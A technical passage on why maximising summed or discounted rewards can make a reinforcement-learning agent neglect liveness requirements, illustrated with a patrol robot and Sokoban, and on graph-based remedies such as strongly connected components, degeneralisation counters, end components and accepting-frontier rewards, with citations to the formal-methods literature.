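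An agent that maximises the sum without a filter is also sensitive to γ. Suppose a Sokoban player has two boxes left and can get one onto its target almost at once, but only with a push that permanently traps the other off target. Both boxes are off target in the next two states and one is off target in every state after that, so m = 2 − γ². The careful solution leaves both boxes off target for 20 states and one for ten more, so m = 2 − γ^20 − γ^30.

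With γ = 0.95, the average is 1.10 for the quick push and 1.43 for the careful solution, so the agent with the highest return traps the box. With γ = 0.99, the averages are 1.02 and 0.44, and the agent solves the puzzle. The preference changes at about γ = 0.97. In both cases, the board and the requirements are the same and the agent is optimal for its reward.

A higher discount factor helps here because the delay happens once, but it doesn't help when the delay recurs. If three requirements are all unmet for nine steps and all met on the tenth, over and over, the run is live. But m is at least 2.7 at the start of each round for every γ below 1, so the filter with c = 1 blocks the run.

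## How the sum can mislead an agent

Maximising the summed reward is safe if γ is high enough and the program can settle all its requirements and keep them settled. The patrol robot can't do this because it has to leave one room to visit the other, and every policy that maximises its summed reward neglects a room. The calculations for the patrol and the other invented examples below don't come from a published source.

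### A robot that never leaves its room

Suppose the robot starts in A. If it waits there forever, only the label for B is 1, so the unmet count is 1 in every state and m = 1. If it patrols A, C, B, C, the count is 1 in the rooms and 2 in the corridor, which averages 1.5 in the long run. The discounted average is slightly higher because the robot's first step takes it into the corridor:

m = (1−γ)(2 + γ + 2γ² + γ³ + …) = (2+γ)/(1+γ)

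With γ = 0.9, (2+γ)/(1+γ) is about 1.53. The starting count is 1, so the return is 0 for waiting and about −0.53 for patrolling. Waiting still has the higher return if γ is raised, since the ratio never falls below 1.5.

A robot that patrols more slowly still gets a lower return than one that never leaves its room. The count is 1 in both rooms and 2 in the corridor, so m is always 1 plus the discounted share of time that the robot spends in the corridor. This share is 0 if the robot waits in its room forever, but it is positive in every live run, because a live run passes through the corridor infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits a thousand steps before each crossing comes within 10⁻⁴⁶ of the return for never crossing. There is no best live run, because the robot can always raise its return by putting off the next crossing.

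With more rooms, the robot neglects more requirements. If ten rooms open onto the same corridor and the robot must keep visiting all of them, the count of unmet requirements is 9 in any room and 10 in the corridor. The robot again stays in the room it is in and neglects the other nine requirements.

A simpler reward, +1 for every step that ends in a required room, has the same flaw. Waiting in A earns 1 per step, while patrolling earns 1 every other step. With γ = 0.9, the return from A is 10 for waiting and about 4.7 for patrolling. Rewarding the robot only when it enters a room from the corridor would make waiting earn nothing, but a robot that goes back and forth between A and the corridor would then earn exactly as much as one that visits both rooms.

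Starvation can also occur when a program is able to meet all its requirements at once. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a workbench and must keep restocking it with parts. The stock has run out, and fetching more takes 30 steps, during which both requirements are unmet. Once the robot is back, both are met for 60 steps, until the stock runs out again and the robot leaves. If the robot stays at the bench instead, only the stock requirement is unmet, so m = 1. If it keeps fetching parts,

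m = 2(1 − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ⁹⁰)

The value of m is about 1.09 for γ = 0.98 and 0.87 for γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises the sum therefore never fetches parts at the lower discount factor but always does at the higher one, with the switch at γ ≈ 0.984. If the parts last only 20 steps, m is above 1 for every γ, so the agent never fetches parts and the stock requirement goes unmet.

### Equal rewards, different outcomes

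In other programs, a live run and a run that starves a requirement earn the same rewards. Suppose a program starts with both labels at 0 and chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to a state with labels (0,1), where the program stays forever. The right branch leads to two states, labeled (0,1) and (1,0), and the program alternates between them forever.

| Branch | Labels after the start | Summed rewards | Live? |
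|---|---|---|---|
| left | (0,1), (0,1), (0,1), … | −1, 0, 0, … | no |
| right | (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), … | −1, 0, 0, … | yes |

On the right, every step after the first settles one requirement and makes the other outstanding. One reward is +1 and the other is −1, so the total is 0. On the left nothing changes, so the total is 0 there too.

Both branches have a return of −1 for every γ. The event filter can't distinguish them, because m* is 1 for both. If c is 1 or less, the filter blocks both branches and the program stops, although a live run exists. If c is above 1, the filter permits both, and half of all runs take the left branch and never meet the second requirement. Even an agent that remembered every reward couldn't tell which branch it was in. It would need to see the labels, or the reward for each requirement separately.

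The left branch has separate returns of 0 for the first requirement and −1 for the second, while the right branch, with γ = 0.9, has returns of about −0.47 and −0.53. One might therefore try giving the second requirement more weight. With weights of 1 and 3, the weighted sum is −3 on the left and about −2.05 on the right, so the agent goes right.

This no longer works if the program has a third branch, which leads to a state with labels (1,0) forever. With the same weights, the third branch has a return of −1 and beats the live one. In general, with weights w₁ and w₂, the two branches that starve a requirement have returns of −w₂ and −w₁. The live branch's return is a weighted average of these two numbers, so at least one of them is at least as high, whatever the weights.

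Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under each. They prove that if any single reward ranks all policies in the same order as the rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return under any reward is a linear function of the discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair. To match the rule, the return under a single reward must also depend on these times only through the returns under the original rewards, so it must be a weighted sum of those returns.

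One rule that Skalse and Abate study, MaxMin, ranks each policy by the lowest of its separate returns. In the program with three branches, the lowest returns are −1, −1 and about −0.53, so MaxMin picks the live branch. They show that no single reward can reproduce the MaxMin ranking unless one of the original rewards gives the lowest return under every policy. They prove similar results for rules that rank the rewards by priority or count how many returns reach a required level.

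These results concern the ranking of all policies, but a programmer may only need the best policy to be live. In the program with three branches, the programmer can easily achieve this by rewarding the agent for choosing the right branch. Skalse and Abate point out that, more generally, any deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others. To write such a reward, however, the programmer would already have to know a live policy. Skalse and Abate prefer to compare whole rankings because agents in complex environments rarely find the exact optimum.

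### Why no reward on the bare state repairs the patrol

In the patrol, even a programmer who knows exactly what the robot should do can't write a reward of this kind. Changing the weights only changes which room the robot neglects. If the requirement to visit A has weight 3 and the requirement to visit B has weight 1, the weighted count is 1 in A, 3 in B and 4 in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, the robot goes to A and stays there. Swapping the weights makes it go to B instead.

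Penalties for waiting, rewards for entering a room and different rewards for each move fail for a more general reason. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same turn in the corridor. If it turns towards A, a robot that starts in B never returns after leaving, and a robot that starts elsewhere never reaches B. The robot therefore visits at most one room infinitely often, and the same is true if the policy turns towards B. For every discounted reward that depends only on the current state and move, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. So under any such reward, at least one optimal policy fails to keep visiting both rooms.

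A live policy may be equally good. For example, if every move earns 0, all policies are optimal, including the strict patrol. But no reward makes the live policies the only optimal ones, so we can never conclude that an agent visits both rooms just because it maximises the reward.

Replacing the discounted return with a long-run average doesn't help. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) restates the known result that deterministic memoryless policies are also enough to maximise a single long-run average reward. It also shows that when there are several such rewards, an agent that updates its memory by fixed rules may need an amount of memory that depends on the system.

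Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which sets of acceptable policies a reward can single out. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between actions a₁ and a₂ in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes a₂ in both states. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, the two actions are equally good in each state, so the unacceptable policy is optimal too. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, a lower reward for a₂ in both states is enough. The patrol fails even this easier test, because no live policy can beat all the policies that starve a room.

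Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. The algorithms for sets of acceptable policies work with deterministic memoryless policies, and no such policy is live in the patrol, so the programmer would first have to enlarge the state, for instance with a counter that records which room is due next.

A reward that depends on the agent's history isn't enough if the policy has no access to that history. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a simulated robot in a building with eight rooms and a corridor. The robot had to keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor and stay out of four others. One of the methods they tested rewarded the robot for entering a required room that it hadn't yet visited in the current round, but the state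 didn't record which rooms it had visited. The learned policy therefore always chose the same action in the corridor, and it failed the task. Random move failures didn't help, because a failed move from the corridor left the robot where it was.

### Choosing at random instead of maximising

A policy without memory can still complete the patrol if it chooses at random. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes a similar game, in which a player at a central point must keep visiting two places. A deterministic player needs one bit of memory to alternate between them, but a player who picks each place with positive probability every time needs no memory and visits both infinitely often with probability one.

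Randomness can replace memory in the same way in every finite Markov decision process with several liveness requirements. *Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) proves that every Müller objective has an optimal policy that is randomised and memoryless. A Müller objective specifies which sets of states a run may visit infinitely often, and the generalised Büchi condition is one example.

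The paper also covers games against an opponent, with or without random outcomes. It proves that randomised memoryless strategies are enough to win these games with probability one if the objective is upward-closed, meaning that visiting additional states infinitely often never turns success into failure. The generalised Büchi condition is upward-closed.

Random choice also balances separate rewards. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that chooses at every step between one unit of one reward and one unit of another. They use this example to suggest that the best choice under MaxMin may depend on what the agent has already received. Tossing a coin at every step does equally well in expected returns. With γ = 0.9, the coin gives an expected return of 5 for each reward, whereas always taking the same action gives 10 for one and 0 for the other.

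Maximising a single reward won't make an agent randomise, however. An appendix to the paper by Skalse and Abate shows that a policy is optimal for a reward exactly when it chooses only from the best actions in each state. If turning towards A and turning towards B are both best in the corridor, then always turning towards A is optimal, and so is tossing a coin to decide. No reward makes the coin toss the only optimal policy, so the randomness has to come from the way the agent uses its values.

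*Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* pairs its event filter with a sampler that supplies this randomness. An agent that always takes an action with the highest value stays in A, but with c = 2 the sampler keeps the robot visiting both rooms. With c = 1, the sampler has no move to choose from.

The strict patrol gets from A to B in two steps. The random robot is slower, taking more than twenty steps in about 1.7 per cent of cases, and there is no upper limit on the wait. Its summed reward is nevertheless higher than the strict patrol's, with an m of about 1.34 from A when γ = 0.9, because it spends only a third of its time in the corridor, compared with half for the strict patrol.

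Some learning methods fall between the greedy agent and the random sampler. They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a lower temperature τ makes the agent favour higher values more strongly. With γ = 0.9, waiting in A has a value of 0 and leaving has a value of −0.1. The robot therefore leaves about 27 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1, but only about once in 22,000 steps at τ = 0.01. Its runs are still live with probability one, but few applications could tolerate such long gaps.

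Exploration can hide starvation during training for the same reason. Oura and colleagues trained their robot with occasional random moves and made these rarer over time, so that the robot would eventually follow its learned policy. A patrol robot trained this way on the summed reward may visit both rooms regularly at first, but stop doing so once the random moves become rare.

The deep reinforcement learning experiments in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* produced a deterministic policy, so random choices could not make up for a misleading sum. The test program requires certain numbers of freight and maintenance trains to arrive, and once they have, the requirements are permanently satisfied. A deterministic policy that maximises the sum can succeed at tasks like this, but not at the patrol.

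Random choice doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. In the program with two branches, a sampler that picks uniformly among the permitted events takes the left branch half the time and can't come back. This is consistent with the theorem on Müller objectives, which guarantees only that a suitable randomised policy exists, and here that policy always goes right.

In a finite program, random choice is safe if, after any sequence of permitted events, further permitted events can still lead to each acceptance set. The earlier argument for a single requirement then applies to each acceptance set. The patrol meets this condition with c = 2, but the program with two branches doesn't.

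### Warning signs

A rising return doesn't show that an agent is meeting its requirements. In the patrol, the return from A rises from −0.53 to 0 when the robot stops patrolling and settles in one room. It is safer to record, for each requirement separately, the longest stretch during which its label stays at 1. Four features of a task suggest that such a check is necessary:

- The program can only meet its requirements in turn. The programmer can compare the average unmet count of the best live loop with that of loops that neglect a requirement. In the patrol these averages are 1.5 and 1, so an agent that maximises the sum has a reason to neglect a room.

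- Meeting one requirement involves a long detour. It matters how many other requirements are unmet on the way, and how long the benefit lasts afterwards. The workbench robot's 30-step trip is worthwhile if the parts last 60 steps and γ is high enough, but not if they last only 20.

- Some choices are irreversible. For each such choice, the programmer needs to check that a single run can still meet all the requirements afterwards. In the hall with the two one-way doors, for example, each requirement is still achievable but no run meets both.

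- The discount factor is low compared with the length of the task. In the earlier Sokoban example, this is why the agent traps a box at γ = 0.95. Oura and colleagues prove that their own method, which adds a record of visited acceptance sets to the state, finds a policy with a positive probability of success if γ is close enough to 1 and such a policy exists. With their reward, a policy that fails eventually stops earning, so a successful one overtakes it as γ rises. A patrol robot that gets +1 per step in a required room keeps earning while it waits in A, so raising γ doesn't make it leave.

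## Tracking acceptance sets when the system is known

Adding the rewards hides which requirement is unmet. When a program has finitely many states and a computer can list them all, an algorithm can instead keep one acceptance set per requirement and use the graph of states and moves to work out which moves to allow. This requires no rewards or discount factor. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* describes such a method alongside the event filter.

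### Finding the live components

Each requirement i has its own acceptance set F_i, the states where its label is 0. We assume for now that each move has a fixed outcome.

A strongly connected component is a group of states that can all reach one another, made as large as possible. A state that lies on no cycle forms a component by itself, but a run can't stay there. Call a component live if it contains a cycle and at least one state from every acceptance set. The method then has four steps:

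1. Build the graph of all states that the program can reach, with an arrow for every move.
2. Divide the graph into strongly connected components.
3. Keep the live components.
4. Search backwards from them to find the winning states, from which a live component is reachable. Permit a move only if it leads to a winning state.

Tarjan's algorithm, the best-known way to carry out step 2, takes time proportional to the number of states and moves, and the backward search takes no longer.

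The method checks components because the states that a run visits infinitely often can all reach one another, so they lie in a single component. If the run is live, that component contains a state from every acceptance set. Conversely, a program inside a live component can visit a state from each acceptance set in turn, return to its starting point and repeat the circuit forever. A live run therefore exists from a state exactly when that state can reach a live component. *On-the-Fly Emptiness Checks for Generalized Büchi Automata*, by Couvreur, Duret-Lutz and Poitrenaud, uses the same test to decide whether an automaton accepts any run.

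The test distinguishes the two branches with equal summed rewards, because the state on the left never meets F₂, while the pair on the right meets both sets. It also keeps the robot out of the hall that has two one-way doors. The hall is not a winning state, because waiting there meets neither set and each door leads to a place that meets only one. In the four-state program where the original filter can get stuck, no live component is reachable after event e, so the method forbids e from the start.

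### Why the method is sound and complete

From any point in a live run, the rest of the run is also live, so a live component is still reachable and the current state is winning. Every move of a live run therefore leads to a winning state, and the method permits it, which proves completeness.

To show soundness, suppose a sampler picks uniformly among the permitted moves. It never gets stuck, because every winning state has a move towards a live component or, if already in one, along a cycle. Permitted moves can also lead from every winning state to each acceptance set, so by the earlier argument for finite programs, the sampler visits each set infinitely often with probability one. Since there are finitely many sets, it also visits all of them infinitely often with probability one.

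The argument applies to every winning state, so it still holds when the sampler moves from one live component to another or passes through states that belong to none.

Each permitted move must keep a probability above some fixed positive number, though the choice need not be uniform. Suppose the patrol robot, when in a room at step t, leaves with probability 2^(−t). Every move remains possible at every step, but the expected number of departures is at most 1, so with probability one the robot eventually stays in one room forever.

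Some such condition on the choices is unavoidable. The whole patrol is one live component, so the method permits every move, including waiting, and a robot could wait in A forever without making a forbidden move. No complete method that checks one move at a time could prevent this, because any finite wait can be the start of a live run.

A scheduler that alternates between policies can fail where one that picks at random succeeds. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives each requirement its own policy and uses a scheduler to choose which policy makes each move. In one example, an office robot has to reach two places in opposite directions, and each policy takes the shortest route to its own place. If the policies alternate, the robot can move back and forth between two positions in the middle forever. If the scheduler picks a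 policy at random at each step, the robot reaches both places with probability one.

Avni and colleagues prove a general version for "infinitely often" requirements in a strongly connected graph. Random scheduling meets all of them with probability one if each policy's expected time to its next target stays below some fixed bound, whatever has happened so far. The result fails without such a bound. They construct policies that each succeed alone but visit their targets at exponentially growing intervals, and show that for any random scheduler, some pair of these policies has a positive probability of missing a requirement when combined.

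The theorem gives a modular way to run a program inside a live component. Each requirement needs only a policy that heads for its own acceptance set, and a programmer can add a requirement without changing the existing policies. In the patrol, scheduling a "go to A" policy and a "go to B" policy by coin toss produces exactly the same behavior as the uniform sampler.

The component method must still be applied first, because a general graph may contain irreversible choices. Avni and colleagues therefore assume that whenever each requirement is still achievable separately, all of them are achievable together. The building with the hall violates this assumption.

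### Adding a counter

A deterministic controller can't choose at random, and in the patrol it can't decide where to turn from the robot's position alone, so it needs memory. Degeneralisation turns n acceptance sets into one and provides this memory by adding a counter j that records which requirement is due next.

A state of the enlarged system is a pair (s, j), where j is a counter that starts at 1. When the program leaves s, the counter advances if s is in F_j and otherwise stays the same. After n, it returns to 1. The enlarged system has a single acceptance set, the pairs (s, 1) with s in F₁.

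A run of the enlarged system visits this set infinitely often exactly when the original run visits every F_i infinitely often. After each visit the counter moves to 2, and to return to 1 it must pass through all the other numbers, moving past each one only when the run visits the corresponding set. Conversely, if the run keeps visiting every set, the counter never stays at one number forever, so it completes infinitely many rounds.

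The patrol has six states, one for each combination of three places and two values of "due next". The value changes only when the robot leaves the room that is due.

| Place | Due next | Possible next states | Strict patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A or C, with B due | go to C |
| A | B | A or C, with B due | go to C |
| B | B | B or C, with A due | go to C |
| B | A | B or C, with A due | go to C |
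| C | A | A or B, with A due | go to A |
| C | B | A or B, with B due | go to B |

The corridor now appears twice, and the controller can turn towards A in one copy and towards B in the other. The single acceptance set contains only the state in which the robot is in A and A is due. Waiting there doesn't help, because B is due one step later. From that state, the strict patrol returns to it every four steps.

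This policy is deterministic and needs no memory beyond the current state of the enlarged system. All its runs are live, not just almost all of them.

The counter's fixed order can make a controller slower. Suppose a robot must keep visiting five rooms numbered 1 to 5 along a line, and always takes the shortest route to the room that is due. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a full round takes 8 steps, including the walk back to room 1. In the order 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, it takes 12, because passing through a room that isn't due doesn't advance the counter.

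### When the counter is unnecessary

Degeneralisation makes a system with n requirements up to n times as large. Couvreur and colleagues give a factor of n if the new automaton marks transitions and n + 1 if it marks states. Their original marks are on transitions, so a version with marked states may need an extra copy to record that a round has just ended. Must-finish labels are already on states, so n copies are enough.

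According to Couvreur and colleagues, people often ignore this growth when only the automaton for the property needs a counter, because such automata are usually small. Of those built from formulas in the literature, 80 per cent had at most two acceptance sets and the rest had between three and six. The growth is a much bigger problem when the sets express weak fairness, the assumption that a process that stays ready to act eventually gets a turn. Behavioral programs resemble this second case because each module with a must-finish label can add another set to the program's own states.

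Whether a solver needs the counter depends on how it searches. A nested depth-first search looks for an accepting state and then starts a second search to see whether that state can reach itself. This works for one acceptance set. Renault, Duret-Lutz and colleagues explain in *Three SCC-based Emptiness Checks for Generalized Büchi Automata* that it needs either degeneralisation or repeated searches when there are several. Component-based checks handle all the sets at once, and the number of times they visit a state or transition doesn't depend on how many sets there are.

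They do this by recording, for each component found so far, which acceptance sets it contains. When the search finds a move that closes a cycle, it merges the components along the cycle and combines their records. In the patrol, a search that starts in A and goes to C finds the move back to A. It merges the two places into a component whose record contains only the acceptance set for A. It then reaches B, finds the move back to C and merges again. The record now contains both sets, which shows that a live run exists without needing six states.

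The permissive method with a random sampler therefore works on the original graph. A counter is needed when the controller must be deterministic and no fixed choice in each state is enough, as in the patrol, or when the available solver handles only one acceptance set. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* uses degeneralisation for programs with several requirements.

### The cost of building the graph

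The component search is fast relative to the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous. In Sokoban, a player and five distinct boxes on 40 free squares have 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35 possible arrangements, or about 2.8 billion. Storing them at 16 bytes each would take 44 GB, not counting the moves between them. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* reports that full exploration was infeasible for large systems under a memory limit of 200 GB. If a program tracks positions as real numbers, the graph is infinite and the method doesn't apply.

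Building the graph during the search can save much work if one live run is enough. In a test by Couvreur and colleagues on a leader-election algorithm, a component-based check found an accepting run after visiting 365 of 287,922 states. A deterministic controller could follow such a run to its cycle and repeat the cycle forever. The permissive method can't stop this early, because it must find every winning state to avoid forbidding a live run.

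Memory-saving shortcuts have a similar drawback. Renault and colleagues show how to combine component-based checks with bit-state hashing. The search ignores collisions in its table of finished states, so it may skip a state it has never visited. Any live component it finds is real, but it can miss others. A controller built from its results might then forbid moves that belong to live runs, making it incomplete.

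### Random outcomes

Strongly connected components are not enough when moves have random outcomes. Suppose the patrol robot has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a pit for good each time it enters the corridor. A, B and C can still reach one another, and together they meet both acceptance sets. But a live run has to enter the corridor infinitely often. The robot's probability of surviving a thousand entries is about 1 in 23,000, and its probability of surviving infinitely many is zero.

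*INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) defines an end component as a set of states, with one or more actions for each, such that the actions never lead outside the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. An agent in an end component can stay there forever by taking only these actions. If it picks among them at random, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability one.

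Every policy also ends up in an end component with probability one. If the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, then with probability one each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. The actions that recur forever therefore never lead outside the states that recur forever. To find a live run, it is enough to look for end components that intersect every acceptance set.

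The classical algorithm finds the strongly connected components, removes every action that might leave its component, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the patrol with the weak floor, it first removes the two moves into the corridor. The three places then no longer form one component, and the algorithm removes the corridor because both of its moves lead elsewhere. Waiting in A and waiting in B remain as separate end components, each of which meets only one acceptance set.

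The algorithm takes polynomial time but may still be slow on large models. Bansal and Singh developed a faster version that removes actions earlier. Only 149 of 368 benchmarks were solved by both algorithms within 240 seconds, although the faster version solved 19 more in total than the classical one.

Once the suitable end components are known, a further graph search determines whether the agent can reach one of them with probability 1. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) mark a state as bad if it can't reach a suitable target. They then remove every action that might lead to a bad state, mark states with no actions left as bad, and repeat. If the starting state is never marked bad, an agent that picks at random among the remaining actions meets every requirement with probability 1.

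The method is now complete only in a weaker sense. It never rules out a policy that succeeds with probability one, but it rules out runs that succeed despite taking an avoidable risk.

For the robot with two old bridges, the search removes both crossings, and the starting state becomes bad. The best the robot can do is maximise its probability of reaching the end component formed by the two rooms and the corridor.

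Only this last calculation uses the actual probabilities. Finding the end components and searching for certain success depend only on which outcomes are possible, so a rough estimate of the probabilities is enough for these steps if it gets the possible outcomes right. When the possible outcomes are also uncertain, the graph alone is not enough. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) handles models with uncertain transition probabilities. It finds the end components by solving linear programs and proves that this still takes polynomial time.

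## Learning with acceptance sets

A component search needs a complete graph of the system. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such graph. It can only try a move, see where it ends up, and check which must-finish labels are 0 there. Reinforcement learning works under these conditions, but the programmer has to express the acceptance sets as a reward.

Most of the methods below use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner replaces Q(s,a) with

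Q(s,a) + μ (r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

where the learning rate μ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. In a finite process the estimates converge to Q* if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers μ at a suitable rate. It never needs to know the transition probabilities.

Work on this problem usually translates a temporal logic formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton may guess once how the run will continue, and after that the input alone determines its state. Requirements such as "eventually stay in A forever" need this guess, but those with must-finish labels don't, because the labels give the acceptance sets directly. The learner only has to track the automaton's current state, so it never builds the combined graph.

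### The accepting frontier

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, reward an agent for visiting an acceptance set only if it has not yet visited that set in the current round. The accepting frontier is the collection of sets still to visit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put all the acceptance sets in the frontier.
2. After each move, give a reward of 1 if the new state belongs to a set in the frontier, and 0 otherwise.
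3. Remove every set that contains the new state.
4. If the frontier is now empty, refill it with all the sets except the one the agent has just visited. Then go back to step 2.

In the two-room patrol, the frontier initially contains both rooms. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and takes a few extra steps before it reaches B.

| Move | Reward | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C to A | 1 | B |
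| wait in A | 0 | B |
| A to C | 0 | B |
| C to A | 0 | B |
| A to C | 0 | B |
| C to B | 1 | A |
| B to C | 0 | A |
| C to A | 1 | B |

With γ = 0.9, a robot that alternates between the rooms without waiting has a return of 1/(1−γ²), or about 5.3. A robot that goes to A and stays there has a return of 1. More generally, an agent that starves a requirement never finishes its current round, so it eventually stops earning rewards. The calculations for the patrol and the other invented examples here don't come from a published source.

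The discount factor still matters, because an early reward can outweigh a long series of later ones. Suppose a robot can either enter a room immediately and never get out, or commute between two rooms and earn a reward on every thirtieth step. Entering the room gives a return of 1, and commuting gives γ²⁹/(1−γ³⁰), which is higher only if γ is above about 0.977.

Step 4 needs an exception when there is only one acceptance set. Refilling the frontier with "all the sets except the one just visited" then leaves it empty, so the agent never receives another reward. The paper's definition lacks this exception, but a programmer can add it by refilling the frontier with the single set.

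Hasanbeig and colleagues state that, when no policy can complete the task, their method converges to a policy that visits as many different acceptance sets as possible. This also requires a high discount factor. With γ = 0.9, visiting one set immediately has a return of 1, while visiting two others after delays of ten and eleven steps has a return of 0.66.

### A reward that depends on hidden history

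In the table, the robot moves from C to A three times and earns rewards of 1, 0 and 1. If the learner sees only the robot's position, it can't tell these situations apart, because the reward depends on the frontier, which depends on the robot's history.

The theorem that some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal therefore no longer applies. In the patrol, a deterministic policy based on position alone always takes the same turn in the corridor, so it earns at most two rewards, and exactly one if it starts in the corridor. A robot that leaves each room at once and picks its turn in the corridor by coin toss reaches the due room half the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 1 + ½(γ² + γ⁴ + …), or about 3.1, which is more than any such deterministic policy can earn.

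Hasanbeig and colleagues give a proposition that would rule out this problem. It states that the frontier depends only on the automaton's current state, not on how the automaton got there. In the proof, they order the "always" parts of the formula and assume that the run satisfies them in that order. In the patrol, neither requirement is part of the other and the robot can visit the rooms in either order, so nothing enforces the order that the proof assumes.

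Oura and colleagues showed the consequences in their eight-room building. Their automaton stays in a single state unless the robot enters a forbidden room, so it does not record visits to the required rooms. The robot's moves succeeded with probability 0.9. Training used a reward of 2, a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 learning sessions of 1,000 episodes each.

The method with the hidden frontier failed, even when the automaton's acceptance sets contained states instead of transitions. Two other methods succeeded. One used an automaton with a single acceptance set, which fixed the order of the two rooms. The other recorded the visited sets in the state and converged faster.

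Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) describe the same flaw in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, with an example almost identical to the patrol. They note that an agent with a table of values can avoid the flaw by choosing at random among equally good actions. This is harder with deep learning methods that produce a deterministic policy. One such method is deep deterministic policy gradient, which Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) use in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, with a separate sub-policy for each automaton state. If the automaton has only one working state, as in the eight-room building, a single sub-policy covers the whole task, so the flaw remains.

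### Recording the frontier in the state

The repair by Oura and colleagues adds a memory vector v to the automaton, with one entry for each acceptance set. Entry i is 0 if the agent still has to visit set i in this round, and 1 if it has done so. After each step, the learner sets the entries for the newly visited sets to 1. If every entry is then 1, it resets them all to 0. A step earns a reward if it belongs to a set whose entry was 0 before the step.

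The enlarged automaton accepts the same runs as the original. Once an agent following a deterministic memoryless policy on the enlarged states settles into a group of states that it will keep revisiting, it earns rewards there for every acceptance set or for none. If it kept missing one set, the vector would never reset, so each of the other entries could change from 0 to 1 only once, and no rewarded step could recur.

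When a round ends, the vector resets to "nothing visited", while Hasanbeig and colleagues leave the set that ended the round out of the sets due next. This changes the best policy in the patrol. With the vector, a robot that finishes a round in B can earn another reward by waiting there one step, because B is due again. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits once in each room has a return of about 6.7 from that point, compared with 4.7 for one that never waits, though both policies are live. The effect did not arise in the eight-room building, where only entering a room from the corridor counted.

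A memory vector takes more space than the counter used in degeneralisation. For n acceptance sets, the counter has n possible values and the vector has 2ⁿ − 1, since the all-ones vector resets immediately. With two sets, the vector has 3 values and the counter has 2, but with ten sets, the vector has 1,023 and the counter has 10.

In return, the agent can visit the sets in any order and earns rewards more often. With a counter, the robot patrolling five rooms along a line earns only one reward every eight steps, even in the best order. If the state contains the frontier and the refill leaves out the last room, the robot can sweep back and forth, completing a round every four steps and earning a reward on every step. Oura and colleagues attribute the faster learning in their experiment to differences like these.

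### A 1 per cent risk

With the frontier in the state, a successful policy beats one that always fails if γ is high enough. But a policy that usually succeeds can still beat one that always succeeds. In the papers by Hasanbeig and by Oura, a policy "satisfies" the formula if it succeeds with any probability above zero. Oura and colleagues leave maximising that probability to future work.

The difficulty arises even with a single acceptance set. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give an example adapted from work by Voloshin, Verma and Yue. An agent chooses once between two actions. Action a always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action b leads to an accepting state at every step with probability 0.99, and to a dead end with probability 0.01. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, the returns are

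action a: 1/(1−γ²)  action b: 0.99/(1−γ)

Action b has the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.01. Raising γ doesn't help, because b yields rewards almost twice as often as a. At γ = 0.99, the return is about 50 for a and 99 for b.

Much larger risks can also increase the expected return. Suppose the safe loop visits an accepting state every d steps, while the risky action succeeds with probability p and, if it succeeds, leads to an accepting state at every step. For γ close to 1, the agent takes the risk whenever p is above 1/d. If d = 10, it takes the risk even when the action fails 89 per cent of the time.

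The frontier reward has the same weakness when the discount factor is constant. Hasanbeig and colleagues state that maximising their reward maximises the probability of success. Their proof treats the expected return as this probability times a multiplier that depends only on the starting state, but the multiplier also depends on how often the chosen policy collects rewards. A robot may choose a building with rooms close together over one with rooms far apart, even if it might fall on the way to the first building. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that the method may miss a policy that succeeds with probability one.

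Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems in an older scheme by Sadigh and colleagues (2014). That scheme uses a Rabin condition, which is a list of pairs of sets. A run meets the condition if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set finitely often and the second infinitely often. The learner picks one pair, penalises visits to its first set and rewards visits to its second.

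In one counterexample, a robot must settle in either of two good cells and never enter a bad one. Its first move always takes it to a good cell, so it can always succeed by staying there. But each pair rewards only one good cell, so a robot that lands in the other moves on and risks entering the bad cell. When both directions of movement are equally likely, the best policy for either pair succeeds with probability 2/3. The other counterexample has a single acceptance set and fails in the same way as the example with actions a and b.

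### Three faithful schemes

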